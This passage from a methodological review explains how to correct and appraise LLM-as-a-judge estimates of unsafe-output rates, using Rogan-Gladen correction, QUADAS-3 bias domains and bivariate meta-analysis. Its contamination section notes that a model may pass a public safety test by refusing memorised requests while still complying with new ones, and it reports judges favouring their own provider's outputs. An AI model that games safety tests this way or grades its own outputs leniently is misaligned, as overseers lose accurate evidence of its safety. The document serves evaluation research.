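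The more precise methods need labels from a random sample of the outputs under test. Suppose the developer instead reuses an old calibration set that is half unsafe. The judge flags 42.5% of that set and people flag 50%, so PPI adds 7.5 points to the judge's 12% and gives 19.5%. Averaging the old set's predictive values gives 27%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 9.3%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many of the outputs are unsafe. In simulations by Lee and colleagues where the true rate differed between the calibration and test sets, only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. It is therefore the better choice for reused labels, provided that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets.

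### Whether error rates carry over to another model

A judge's error rates can differ between chatbots even when its prompt stays the same. Suppose two chatbots both produce 5% unsafe outputs, and the judge has 80% sensitivity on both, but its specificity is 95% on the first and 90% on the second, which discusses sensitive topics more often. The judge flags 8.75% of the first chatbot's outputs and 13.5% of the second's. Correcting both with the first chatbot's error rates gives 5% and 11.3%, so the second chatbot looks more than twice as unsafe.

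When two models share one calibration, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference between them is

θ_A − θ_B = (p_A − p_B)/*J*

A shared correction therefore can't reverse a wrong ranking. It only enlarges the gap.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows this on MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives the true scores. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B beat Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 percentage points. Two judges graded both models' answers.

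| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives −33, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, which is entirely on the wrong side of zero. Calibrating separately for each model gives an interval that includes zero, but dividing by 0.09 makes it very wide, from −64 to +53. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and with Mistral Large as the judge, its intervals narrowly missed the true value.

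Testing whether *J* differs between the models is useful, but a shared correction can be wrong even when the test detects no difference. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied (a true difference of +0.3 points), and the difference in *J* was compatible with zero for both judges. The shared correction still produced estimated differences of −8.9 and −5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero. A developer comparing models should therefore label some outputs from each one.

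### Judges from the same provider

A judge's error rates may also change when it grades its own outputs. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 medical conversations and tested whether four models, each from a different company, would notice that something was missing. A confident answer counted as unsafe. The same four models then graded all the responses.

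GPT-5.5 was unsafe in 14% of conversations according to its own verdicts and in 30% according to the other three judges. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall, approving 84% of all responses while the others approved 72% to 81%. Afrasyab estimates that about 11 of the 16 points remain after adjusting for this leniency. For GPT-5.5 alone, this remaining gap could still be due to chance. Across all four models, judges favoured their own provider's responses (P = 0.04), but Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no such preference. The experiment included only one model per company, so it can't separate a preference for the provider from a preference for a familiar style.

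If the developer calibrated GPT-5.5 on other models' responses, the correction would remove its general leniency but leave the extra 11 points of leniency toward its own responses. Using GPT-5.5 as the only judge also moved it from third safest to second. The four-judge panel's ranking stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab left out. A mixed panel is therefore a reasonable precaution when separate calibration isn't possible.

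### A correction carried through in full

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, too many to compare by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 as a judge. On 164 pairs with human labels, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 different pairs (96.8% specificity).

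| Pairs from | Judged similar | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% |

With these error rates, false alarms and misses cancel at a true rate of about 20%, so the correction hardly changes the last row, but it nearly halves the first. AI reviewers appear to repeat each other 3.5 times as often as human reviewers do in the raw figures, and 6 times as often in the corrected ones.

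Criticisms of the same paper are related, so Kim and colleagues used a *cluster bootstrap* for the intervals. They drew 82 papers at random with replacement and pooled all the pairs from those papers. They then drew a new sensitivity and specificity from the binomial distributions implied by the 164 labels and applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. They repeated this 10,000 times, set any negative rate to zero, and took the middle 95% of the results. The interval for two human reviewers runs from 0% to 7.7%.

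That row depends on the judge's three false alarms. With one false alarm, the corrected rate would be 5.7%, and with six it would be below zero. The calibration set also contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that the judge's error rates carry over to such pairs, which they acknowledge is untested. The mix of cases also differs. In 29% of the calibration set's pairs of different criticisms, both were about the same part of the paper, compared with about 9% of the human pairs that the judge called different. If criticisms of the same part are harder to tell apart, the judge's specificity on human pairs is higher than 96.8%, and the corrected rate of 3.4% is too low.

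### When the corrected rate falls below zero

The correction formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible, whenever the judge flags a smaller share of outputs than its estimated false-alarm rate. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge to measure how often four language models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For films, the raw rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, and three of the four were negative after correction.

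Ravikumar attributes this to the calibration set, which had only 3 missing films, and kept the raw rates as the main result. The published figures also imply that the judge made one mistake on the 43 labelled films, rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalogue. That is a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, higher than three of the raw rates. But its 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 13%, so these labels can't show whether the true rates are near zero or close to the raw ones. For toys, where about half of the recommendations didn't exist, the correction only changed the range from 49%–61% to 44%–65%.

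Reporting a negative corrected rate as zero is reasonable for a single evaluation if the upper limit appears beside it. An analyst averaging several evaluations should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zeros raises the average.

Ravikumar chose the judge by its *net bias*, the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate on the same items. The judge wrongly accepted 8 of 201 titles as real and wrongly rejected 16, so the errors partly cancelled and it understated the share of real titles by only 4 percentage points. Net bias is a better criterion than F1 for choosing a judge to estimate a rate, but how much the errors cancel depends on the mix of items. If only 20% of the titles were real, the same error rates would overstate their share by 6 points.

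### When the human labels are wrong too

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth, so the corrected rate reflects the standard of whoever supplied them. In Afrasyab's study, two clinicians independently labelled 50 responses without knowing which model had written them, and they disagreed on 13. One called 48% of the responses unsafe and the other 30%. The GPT-5.5 judge flagged 16%. Its sensitivity was 7/24 against the stricter clinician's labels and 6/15 against the other's, and the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects its 16% to 48% using the first set of labels and 30% using the second.

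Small human error rates can also badly distort a judge's measured accuracy when failures are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs are truly unsafe, and human labelers have 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. They correctly label 450 outputs as unsafe and mislabel 190 safe ones, so 30% of their 640 "unsafe" labels are wrong. The judge's true sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%. If its errors are unrelated to the human ones, it flags 360 of the 450 and about 10 of the 190, and its measured sensitivity is 58%. If it makes the same false alarms as the labelers, it flags all 190, and its measured sensitivity is 86%.

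Choi and colleagues show that an analyst who knows the human error rates can correct for them first. People call 6.4% of these outputs unsafe, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88 = 5%, the true rate. But the analyst has to estimate those error rates from a smaller set of carefully checked cases, and more ordinary labels can't reduce the uncertainty in those estimates. With one label per output and no information on how reliable the labellers are, the data can't determine the true rate.

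Medical researchers have three main ways to build a better reference standard from imperfect ones. One is a *composite reference standard*, which combines several checks by a rule fixed in advance. For example, an output might count as unsafe if either of two readers says so, or only if both do. If each reader has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity and their errors are independent, the "either" rule has 99% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and the "both" rule has 81% and 99.96%. The more sensitive rule isn't always better, because when only 5% of outputs are unsafe, 43% of those the "either" rule labels unsafe are actually safe. The index test can't be one of the checks, because that would introduce incorporation bias.

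An *expert panel* examines all the evidence on each case and decides together. A majority vote of three such readers would have 97% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity if their errors were independent. Real panels gain less when members think alike or defer to each other. Afrasyab, who is also a physician, served as the third rater and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50 responses. The majority vote therefore nearly always matched their shared rating, and Afrasyab treats it as a secondary reference.

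### Latent class models and shared errors

A *latent class model* does without a reference standard. It treats the truth as unobserved and looks for the prevalence and error rates that best explain the pattern of results from several tests. With three judges, the expected share of outputs that the first two flag and the third clears is

θ × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃

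Each of the other combinations has a similar formula. Three judges produce eight possible combinations of verdicts, which give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence). Two judges give only three numbers for five unknowns, so the analyst would need more data, such as a second set of outputs that has a different prevalence but on which the judges have the same error rates.

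Multiplying the error rates assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among truly unsafe outputs, one judge's miss doesn't make another's more likely, and the same holds for false alarms among safe outputs. Judges that share training data, or that tend to err on the same cases, break this assumption.

Afrasyab's data suggest that the judges tend to miss the same unsafe responses. The stricter clinician called 24 responses unsafe, and the four judges missed 17, 16, 9 and 12 of them. All four missed the same 8 responses, compared with about 2 expected if their misses were independent. Some of the 8 may be the clinician's mistakes, but the more lenient clinician also called 5 responses unsafe that all four judges had approved.

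A latent class model treats such agreement as accuracy. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and 300 of those are too subtle for any of three judges to distinguish from safe outputs. Each judge independently flags 90% of the other 700 and 2% of everything else. The model would fit the data perfectly with a prevalence of 7% and a sensitivity of 90%, so no test of fit could reveal that the true figures are 10% and 64%.

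Statisticians can add terms for dependence between tests, but each new term needs more data or another assumption. Combining checks that fail for different reasons is often better, such as a scan of the system logs, a human reader and a judge from another company. The developer should also have experts read some of the outputs that every judge cleared. In this example, a random sample of 300 such outputs would contain about 10 unsafe ones, while the latent class model predicts almost none.

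## Judging the risk of bias of each estimate

Every correction in the previous section relies on a study of the judge's errors, and that study may be flawed. If annotators could see the judge's verdicts, for instance, its measured sensitivity is probably too high, and no formula gives the size of the error. Reviewers look for such flaws in phases 5 and 6 of QUADAS-3, which they complete once for each selected estimate, according to the University of Bristol.

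### Domains, questions and answers

Phase 5 has four domains. *Participants* covers how researchers chose the cases, and *index test* covers how they ran and interpreted the test. *Target condition* covers how they decided which cases truly had the condition. *Analysis*, which replaced the "flow and timing" domain of QUADAS-2, covers which cases they counted and how.

In each domain, reviewers answer a few *signalling questions*, worded so that "yes" is the reassuring answer. They can also answer "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". "No information" replaces "unclear", which could mean either that the paper left something out or that the reviewer couldn't decide. Reviewers then use the answers to judge the domain as low risk, high risk or insufficient information. The companion guide, *QUADAS-3 Explanation and Elaboration* (2026), explains how to interpret the questions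 and reach the judgements.

The table gives the main concerns in each domain and a translation for AI evaluations.

| Domain | In a medical study | In an AI evaluation | Applicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Did researchers enrol a consecutive or random sample and avoid a case-control design? | Did evaluators sample cases at random? Do safe and unsafe cases come from the same source? | Do the cases resemble those in the setting of interest? |
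| Index test | Did readers interpret the test without knowing the diagnosis? Did researchers fix the threshold in advance? | Did evaluators fix the judge's version, prompt and threshold before scoring? Could the judge have learned the labels in training? | Would users run the same judge in the same way? |
| Target condition | Is the reference standard likely to be right? Did the people applying it not know the test result? | Can annotators recognise subtle harm? Did they label without seeing the judge's verdict? | Does "unsafe" mean what the question means by it? |
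| Analysis | Did researchers count every participant, including those with inconclusive results? | Did evaluators count crashed runs, unreadable verdicts and cases that annotators couldn't assess? | Not judged |

In phase 6, reviewers combine the domain judgements into an overall judgement and record their reasons. The usual rule, as in QUADAS-2, is that an estimate is at high risk of bias overall if any domain is at high risk, and at low risk only if all four domains are at low risk.

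### Why bias and applicability are separate

A biased estimate is wrong for the study's own question, while an estimate with poor applicability may be right, but for a different question. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, a review of a tissue stain for a cancer mutation, rated 16 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias for the target condition, but had no high concerns about applicability. A single rating would have hidden that all the studies looked for the right mutation but many had weaknesses in how they established which tumours had it.

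The remedies also differ. A reviewer can sometimes reweight an estimate to fit a new mix of cases, as in the earlier example of blatant and borderline violations. If annotators copied the judge's verdicts, somebody has to label the cases again.

Reviewers do seem to confuse risk of bias with applicability. Holmes, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the difference between risk of bias and concerns regarding applicability*, collected 50 Cochrane reviews that reported high concerns about the applicability of a reference standard, to check how many of the stated reasons were really about bias. The same confusion can easily arise in AI evaluations. If a question is about harmful outputs, annotators who labelled breaches of a company's policy instead create an applicability problem, while annotators who tried to label harm but often missed it create a bias problem.

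### Why the answers don't add up to a score

Suppose a reviewer awards a point for each of ten good practices. One study of an LLM judge gets nine points, but its annotators adopted the judge's verdict whenever they were unsure. Another gets seven because it doesn't publish its code, describe its annotators or justify its sample size. The first study's sensitivity estimate is less trustworthy even though its score is higher.

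One problem is that such scores mix bias with how completely a study is reported. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* separates the two and gives an example of a score that means little. A review reported an average of 74.4% on the Radiomics Quality Score for ten studies of neural networks. Researchers designed that score for a different method, in which software extracts predefined features from a scan, so some of its items needed reinterpreting to apply to neural networks.

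A total score also doesn't show the direction of each bias. Two flaws that both inflate sensitivity bias the estimate more than two that roughly cancel, but a study loses the same number of points for either pair.

### Training-data contamination

*Contamination* means that test questions, their answers or close variants were in a model's training data. The closest flaw in a medical study is a radiologist reading a scan after seeing the biopsy result. In the medical AI review *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, overlap between the patients in the training and test sets was enough on its own for a rating of high risk of bias.

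Reviewers don't agree on which domain this flaw belongs in. That review placed it under flow and timing, while *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis of Cervical Degenerative Diseases* placed it under the index test and counted it against both bias and applicability. The index test domain fits better when a judge has seen the labels, because that resembles unblinded reading. Whichever domain they choose, reviewers should count the flaw only once.

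Contamination closely resembles unblinded reading only when the contaminated model is the judge. If a judge catches 75% of new unsafe outputs and has memorised the labels of 40% of the unsafe outputs in the test set, its measured sensitivity is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%.

A contaminated model is better compared to a patient who has memorised the letters on an eye chart, because the model is the one being examined. The direction of the error depends on the target condition. A model that has memorised the answers to a dangerous-capability test looks more capable than it is, which is a false positive. A public safety test can produce a false negative, because a model that has learned to refuse the exact requests in the test may still comply with new ones.

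Contamination is also harder to prevent and detect. Although a hospital can withhold a biopsy result from a radiologist, an evaluator can't do the same with a question the model has already trained on. Bean and colleagues think contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith, and warn that memorising part of an answer or closely related material can also undermine a result. They add that even without a leak, techniques gradually come to fit a popular benchmark as many developers keep the ones that raise its score.

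The best check for memorisation is to test the model on similar, unpublished questions. Suppose a model answers 60% of new questions correctly and 95% of those it has memorised. If it has memorised 30% of a 1,000-question benchmark, it scores about 70.5%, which is 10.5 points higher than its expected score on new questions. A test of 200 unpublished questions has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it would probably reveal that gap. If the model has memorised only 10% of the benchmark, the gap is 3.5 points and the test would probably not detect it. Bean and colleagues note that scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, dropped significantly when researchers wrote new questions of the same kind.

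A leaked benchmark can affect every later study that uses it, whereas an unblinded radiologist affects only one. Pooling the affected studies would narrow the interval without removing the error. The dental framework does not solve the problem of undisclosed contamination in closed models, so reviewers will often have to answer "no information".

### The joint exercise on leaks and fraud

In July 2025, government institutes from nine members of an international network jointly tested AI agents. One strand covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and another covered cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in English and in each of eight other languages. Two other language models then graded each transcript as a pass or a fail, and so did people.

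QUADAS-3 can be applied to the judges but not to the agents' pass rates, which aren't estimates of accuracy. Those rates ranged from about 33% to 57% for Model A and from 14% to 35% for Model B. Among the judges, Model C disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of transcripts, depending on the language, and Model D on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's summary of the project, *International joint testing exercise*. The appraisal below uses Model C's disagreement rate and the earlier question of how accurately an LLM judge detects unsafe actions in agent transcripts from ordinary use.

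The organisers ran each combination of 156 tasks, 9 languages and 2 agents once, so the flow diagram begins with 2,808 transcripts. The listed source datasets add up to 158 tasks, and a reviewer would ask about the difference.

**Participants.** The organisers took most tasks from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya's team wrote ten new ones. They adapted some from chat tests by turning questions into instructions. In many safety test sets, a case's source determines its label. This design avoids that weakness because a transcript from a malicious task counts as safe if the agent refused. But the organisers chose tasks for their relevance to the two risks, and the risk of bias is hard to judge because the report doesn't explain how they chose among the relevant ones.

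Concern about applicability is high because the tasks were staged and the tools only simulated real ones. For example, a simulated GitHub search didn't accept GitHub's usual syntax. Agents appeared to notice the simulation in at least seven English-language transcripts.

**Index test.** The judges graded the transcripts before people did, so they could not have used the human labels. Contamination is also a smaller worry for the judges than for the agents, because the tasks were mostly public but the transcripts were new.

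The judges' prompt is a weaker point. Its first version listed only ways to fail, and the organisers later rewrote it to also define passes. It is unclear whether they refined the wording on the same transcripts they then scored. The prompt also asked the judges to decide whether each task was malicious, although the organisers already knew. The judges sometimes got this wrong, and in one case classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign. France's team tried a prompt without this step, and Model C might have agreed with people more often if the main test had used that prompt.

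**Target condition.** It is harder to tell whether the annotators worked blind to the judges' evaluations. Seah and colleagues write that these evaluations were "available as a reference" during human annotation. But elsewhere they write that, after feedback on the previous exercise, the organisers kept the judges' assessments off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators. UK AISI's summary describes the annotation as a review of the judges' responses.

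A reviewer would answer "no" to the question about blinding after reading only the first passage, and "probably yes" after reading only the second. The passages are compatible, since a separate sheet makes the verdicts less prominent without hiding them. Annotators whose job is to check a judge also have a reason to look at the verdicts. The most reasonable answer is therefore "probably no", which puts the estimate at high risk of bias. The answer would become "yes" if the organisers confirmed that annotators finished their labels before opening the other sheet.

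Seeing Model C's verdicts could have made annotators disagree with it considerably less often. Suppose they would have disagreed on 30% of transcripts if they had been blind to the verdicts, but adopted Model C's verdict in a quarter of those cases because they saw it. The measured disagreement rate would be 22.5%, close to the reported average.

The labels also have problems unrelated to blinding. Annotators disagreed on questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The methods section describes a check by other institutes for the English labels, but not for labels in other languages.

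Applicability is another concern, because an agent could be marked "fail" without being unsafe. Agents failed if they refused a harmless task or, on some harmless tasks, if they couldn't work the tools. Technical failures with the tools affected about 30% of harmless tasks in English.

**Analysis.** Annotators could mark a transcript "NA" if they couldn't assess it, but the judges had no such option. The organisers left these transcripts out of the disagreement rate. Suppose annotators marked 10 of 156 transcripts "NA" and the judge disagreed with them on 34 of the other 146, or 23%. The rate for all 156 could be from 22% to 28%, and the higher end is more plausible because the excluded transcripts are likely to be hard ones. Some annotators also used "NA" more readily than others, which makes the languages harder to compare.

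| Domain | Risk of bias | Applicability concern |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Insufficient information | High: staged tasks, simulated tools |
| Index test | Insufficient information | Insufficient information: unnamed models |
| Target condition | High: annotators could consult the verdicts | High: "fail" includes refusing harmless tasks |
| Analysis | High: unassessable cases left out | Not judged |
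| Overall | High | High |

The table does not list the reliance on single runs, because this affects precision more than bias. An agent might pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so repeated runs would give a more precise estimate. The organisers note that a 2-point difference in pass rate is about three tasks.

It is also hard to tell from a disagreement rate which errors a judge makes. Across both agents, about 35% of transcripts passed. Ignoring the "NA" cases, Model C's average disagreement of 23% is consistent with any sensitivity to failures from 65% to 100% and any specificity from 34% to 100%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, which suggests that most of their errors were missed failures. A judge that failed every transcript without reading it would have disagreed with people about 35% of the time, so Model C's 23% is only a moderate improvement.

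The result is still useful despite its high risk of bias, because we know the likely direction of each flaw. Deferring to the judges and dropping hard cases would both make the judges look better, so their true disagreement with blind annotators may be higher than reported. Mistakes in the human labels would probably make the judges look worse. The exercise is therefore good evidence that judges and annotators often disagree about agent transcripts.

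The 23% disagreement rate is weaker evidence for the report's claim that models are worse evaluators than people. Testing that claim would require a second person to label the same transcripts independently. The two clinicians in Afrasyab's study of medical chatbots disagreed on 26% of responses, so a second person might disagree with the first at least as often as the model did.

The comparison between the two judges is more trustworthy than either rate. Medical reviewers assess comparisons with an additional tool, QUADAS-C, which includes questions about whether both tests were used on the same cases. Models C and D graded the same transcripts against the same labels, so most of the flaws affect both. But Model D's developer claims support only for English, so the 5-point gap between the two models' averages may be partly due to language.

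### How well reviewers agree

Two careful reviewers could fill in that table differently, especially the row on the target condition. *Piloting QUADAS-3* (Tomlinson, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers tested the tool in four stages before publishing it: a test by the steering group on five papers, a workshop with 16 people, interviews with seven researchers who thought aloud while using the tool, and trials in five systematic reviews. Users liked the assessment of single estimates and the ideal trial, and their suggestions led to clearer wording and more prompts. This is evidence that people find the tool usable, but not that they reach the same judgements with it.

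The cancer stain review rated 20 of 28 estimates at high risk of bias for participants, mainly because studies selected tumours in ways that could make the test look more accurate than it is. It also rated 13 estimates at high risk for the index test. One reviewer made the judgements and a second verified them. This catches mistakes, but it can't measure agreement, because the second reviewer, like an unblinded labeller, starts from the first one's answers.

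Reviewers on the same team can agree closely. In *Application, performance and limitations of artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prediction*, a review of research on facial pain, two reviewers who used QUADAS-2 independently reached a kappa of 0.88. But they may share habits that reviewers on another team lack. The dental framework cites two reviews of AI for detecting tooth decay. One found low risk in every domain for 11 of 42 studies, and the other rated 19 of 23 studies at low risk. The reviews covered partly different studies and one had modified the tool, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the reviewers.

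Agreement was lower in the review of 445 AI benchmarks. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and Bean and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.524 over 30 questions. They used the Brennan-Prediger version, which sets the chance agreement *E* in the earlier kappa formula to 1/*k* for a question with *k* options. A kappa of 0.524 means 76% agreement on a question with two options and 64% on one with four. If reviewers agreed 76% of the time on whether estimates were at high risk of bias, they would differ on about 7 of 28. The questions covered benchmark design rather than risk of bias, so the figure is only a rough guide to the agreement reviewers of AI evaluations should expect.

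Teams can reduce such differences by writing decision rules before they start, as the reviewers of bone-loss studies did. For an LLM judge, one rule might be that annotators count as blind only if the paper states that they couldn't see the judge's verdicts. Two people should then apply the rules independently to a few papers and discuss any disagreements before rating the rest.

### Checklists made for AI

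Several checklists cover problems specific to AI, but they assess different things.

| Tool | What reviewers assess | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUADAS-3 | One accuracy estimate | Selection of cases, blinding, thresholds, dropped cases | Questions specific to AI training data |
| Checklist by Bean and colleagues | A benchmark | Definitions, sampling, reused data, contamination, statistics, error analysis | Blinding of annotators, dropped cases |
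| BetterBench | A benchmark over its whole life cycle | Good practice at each stage | The bias of a particular published result |
| "QUADAS-AI", as reviews use it | A study of medical AI | Data splits, external validation | An agreed list of questions |

The checklist by Bean and colleagues is the strongest on whether a benchmark measures what its name implies. Designers who follow it define the phenomenon, test for unrelated skills such as following a strict output format, and keep some questions unpublished. Its items on human raters cover their demographics and how to represent their disagreements. The joint exercise could satisfy all of these and still have the blinding problem. Bean and colleagues suggest publishing the completed checklist with an explanation for each skipped item, which is more informative than a total score.

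BetterBench (Reuel et al., 2024) presents best practices for the whole life cycle of a benchmark, so it is useful for choosing or maintaining one. But a well-run benchmark can still produce a biased result if someone tests a contaminated model on it or publishes only the best of ten runs.

QUADAS-AI was meant to adapt the medical tool to AI. Its development protocol, *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (2024), describes a plan for experts to agree on the tool's questions through rounds of voting. An item would go forward to a final meeting only if at least 75% of the experts rated it important. The team aimed to finish by the end of 2024. A search reported in the dental framework, run on 30 September 2026, found no final version.

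Some reviews nevertheless report using it, and their versions differ. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection* uses four domains, *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma* uses five, and *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* uses seven, including code availability and readiness for clinical use. The carotid review counted reliance on closed-access data as a reason for high or uncertain risk. Open code and data help outsiders check a result, but withholding them doesn't raise or lower a sensitivity estimate. These versions again mix bias, reporting and usefulness, which QUADAS-3 separates.

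In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026) found 46 frameworks for evaluating clinical AI. Most were reporting guidelines, and the team judged that only 11.4% were rigorous about validation for the intended use.

For now, a reviewer of LLM judges can use QUADAS-3 and add a few questions. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI* is an example from medicine, with added questions on data leakage, overlap between training and test sets, and pretraining on the same group of patients. For a judge, the reviewer could ask whether its developers might have trained it on the labelled cases, whether the evaluators refined its prompt on separate cases, and whether the provider changed the model during the study. The reviewer needs to assign each question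 a domain and a decision rule before reading the first paper.

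## Pooling sensitivity and specificity

Once reviewers have judged each estimate, they can pool the ones that answer the same question. In a hypothetical example, three *sites* (teams that each run an evaluation with their own setup) test one LLM judge against expert labels. Each site words the judge's instructions differently, so the judge flags outputs more readily at some sites than at others.

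| Site | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 95% | 70% | 44 |
| Middle threshold | 87% | 87% | 45 |
| High threshold | 70% | 95% | 44 |
| Simple average | 84% | 84% | 28 |

The simple average is worse than any single result, as in the earlier example of a strict and a lenient study, because averaging points on a bowed ROC curve gives a point below the curve. Averaging the log odds gives 87% for both measures and an odds ratio of about 44, which agrees with all three sites. But even this average does not show that the sites differ, or that sites with high sensitivity have low specificity.

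### The bivariate model

The bivariate model, which Reitsma and colleagues adapted for test accuracy in 2005, describes the data at two levels. Within each site, the counts follow binomial distributions:

true positives ~ Binomial(number of unsafe outputs, sensitivity at that site)

true negatives ~ Binomial(number of safe outputs, specificity at that site)

This level accounts for sampling error and can handle perfect scores. If a judge catches all 10 unsafe outputs at a site, the logit of its sensitivity is infinite. Older methods add 0.5 to each cell, which lowers the sensitivity from 100% to 95.5%. Takwoingi, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies*, warn that this biases accuracy downwards. The binomial version doesn't need this correction.

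Between sites, the true logit sensitivities and logit specificities follow a joint normal distribution with five parameters:

- μ_A, the mean logit sensitivity
- μ_B, the mean logit specificity
- σ_A², the variance of logit sensitivity between sites
- σ_B², the variance of logit specificity between sites
- ρ, the correlation between the two across sites

When sites use different thresholds, ρ is usually negative. Suppose both means are 1.9 (87%), both standard deviations are 0.8 and ρ is −0.8. If a new site finds 95% sensitivity, the model predicts a specificity of about 74%. An analyst who pooled the two measures separately would still expect 87%.

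The model assumes that the sampling errors of sensitivity and specificity within a site are independent, which is reasonable in medicine because the two measures come from different patients. That assumption is less safe for an AI test set that pairs each harmful request with a harmless near-copy, because a judge's errors on the two may be correlated.

### The HSROC model

Rutter and Gatsonis published the HSROC model in 2001. It starts from the share of outputs that the judge flags at site *i*:

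logit(share flagged) = (θᵢ + αᵢX) × exp(−βX)

where X is +½ for unsafe outputs and −½ for safe ones. The accuracy αᵢ varies between sites with mean Λ and variance σ_α². The threshold θᵢ varies independently of it, with mean Θ and variance σ_θ². Despite its name, a higher θᵢ means that the judge flags more. The shape β is the same for all sites, because one site contributes only one point and can't reveal the shape of a curve.

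If β is zero, αᵢ is the log diagnostic odds ratio and θᵢ is half the difference between logit sensitivity and logit specificity. In the older Moses-Littenberg regression, αᵢ corresponds to D and θᵢ to half of S. The three sites in the opening example differ in threshold (θᵢ is 1.05, 0 and −1.05) but hardly at all in accuracy (αᵢ is about 3.8 at each site).

Harbord, Deeks and colleagues (2007) worked out when the two models are identical. They are when the analyst adds no *covariates* (study characteristics that might explain differences), and also when sensitivity and specificity have the same covariates. Each set of five parameters then converts exactly into the other. For instance:

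β = ln(σ_B/σ_A)

ρ = (σ_α²/4 − σ_θ²)/(σ_α²/4 + σ_θ²)

The second formula shows that the correlation is negative when variation in threshold outweighs variation in accuracy, and positive when accuracy varies more.

*metandi* (Harbord and Whiting, 2009) fits the model to 17 studies of lymphangiography, an X-ray test for cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes.

| Bivariate parameter | Estimate | HSROC parameter | Estimate |
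|---|---|---|---|
| μ_A | 0.73 | Λ | 2.19 |
| μ_B | 1.64 | Θ | 0.07 |
| σ_A² | 0.12 | σ_α² | 0.79 |
| σ_B² | 0.82 | σ_θ² | 0.12 |
| ρ | 0.24 | β | 0.94 |

The means correspond to a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 84%. Harbord and Whiting prefer calculating likelihood ratios from this pair to pooling each study's own ratios. The correlation is slightly positive, but its 95% interval runs from −0.61 to 0.83, so even with 17 studies we can't tell whether the studies differ more in threshold or in accuracy.

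### A summary point or a summary curve

A summary point (one sensitivity and one specificity) is useful if all the studies used the same threshold. If they used different ones, the point doesn't describe the test at any particular threshold, and a curve is better. In their guide to mental health reviews, Takwoingi and colleagues illustrate both with a questionnaire for bipolar disorder. Of 30 studies, 19 used the recommended threshold of 7 points and gave a summary sensitivity of 65% and specificity of 79%. The curve used all 30 studies and gave a sensitivity of 70% at their median specificity of 77%.

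The curve comes from holding accuracy at its mean and letting the threshold vary:

logit(sensitivity) = Λ × exp(−β/2) − exp(−β) × logit(specificity)

For the three sites with the LLM judge, Λ is about 3.8 and β is zero. A developer who needs 90% specificity can then expect about 83% sensitivity, and one who can accept 80% specificity can expect about 92%. The curve doesn't show how to word the instructions to reach either point, because it doesn't record which threshold produced which result.

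If β isn't zero, the diagnostic odds ratio changes along the curve. On the lymphangiography curve, the ratio is about 7 at a specificity of 70% and 24 at 95%. But the interval for β includes zero, so the true curve might have a constant odds ratio.

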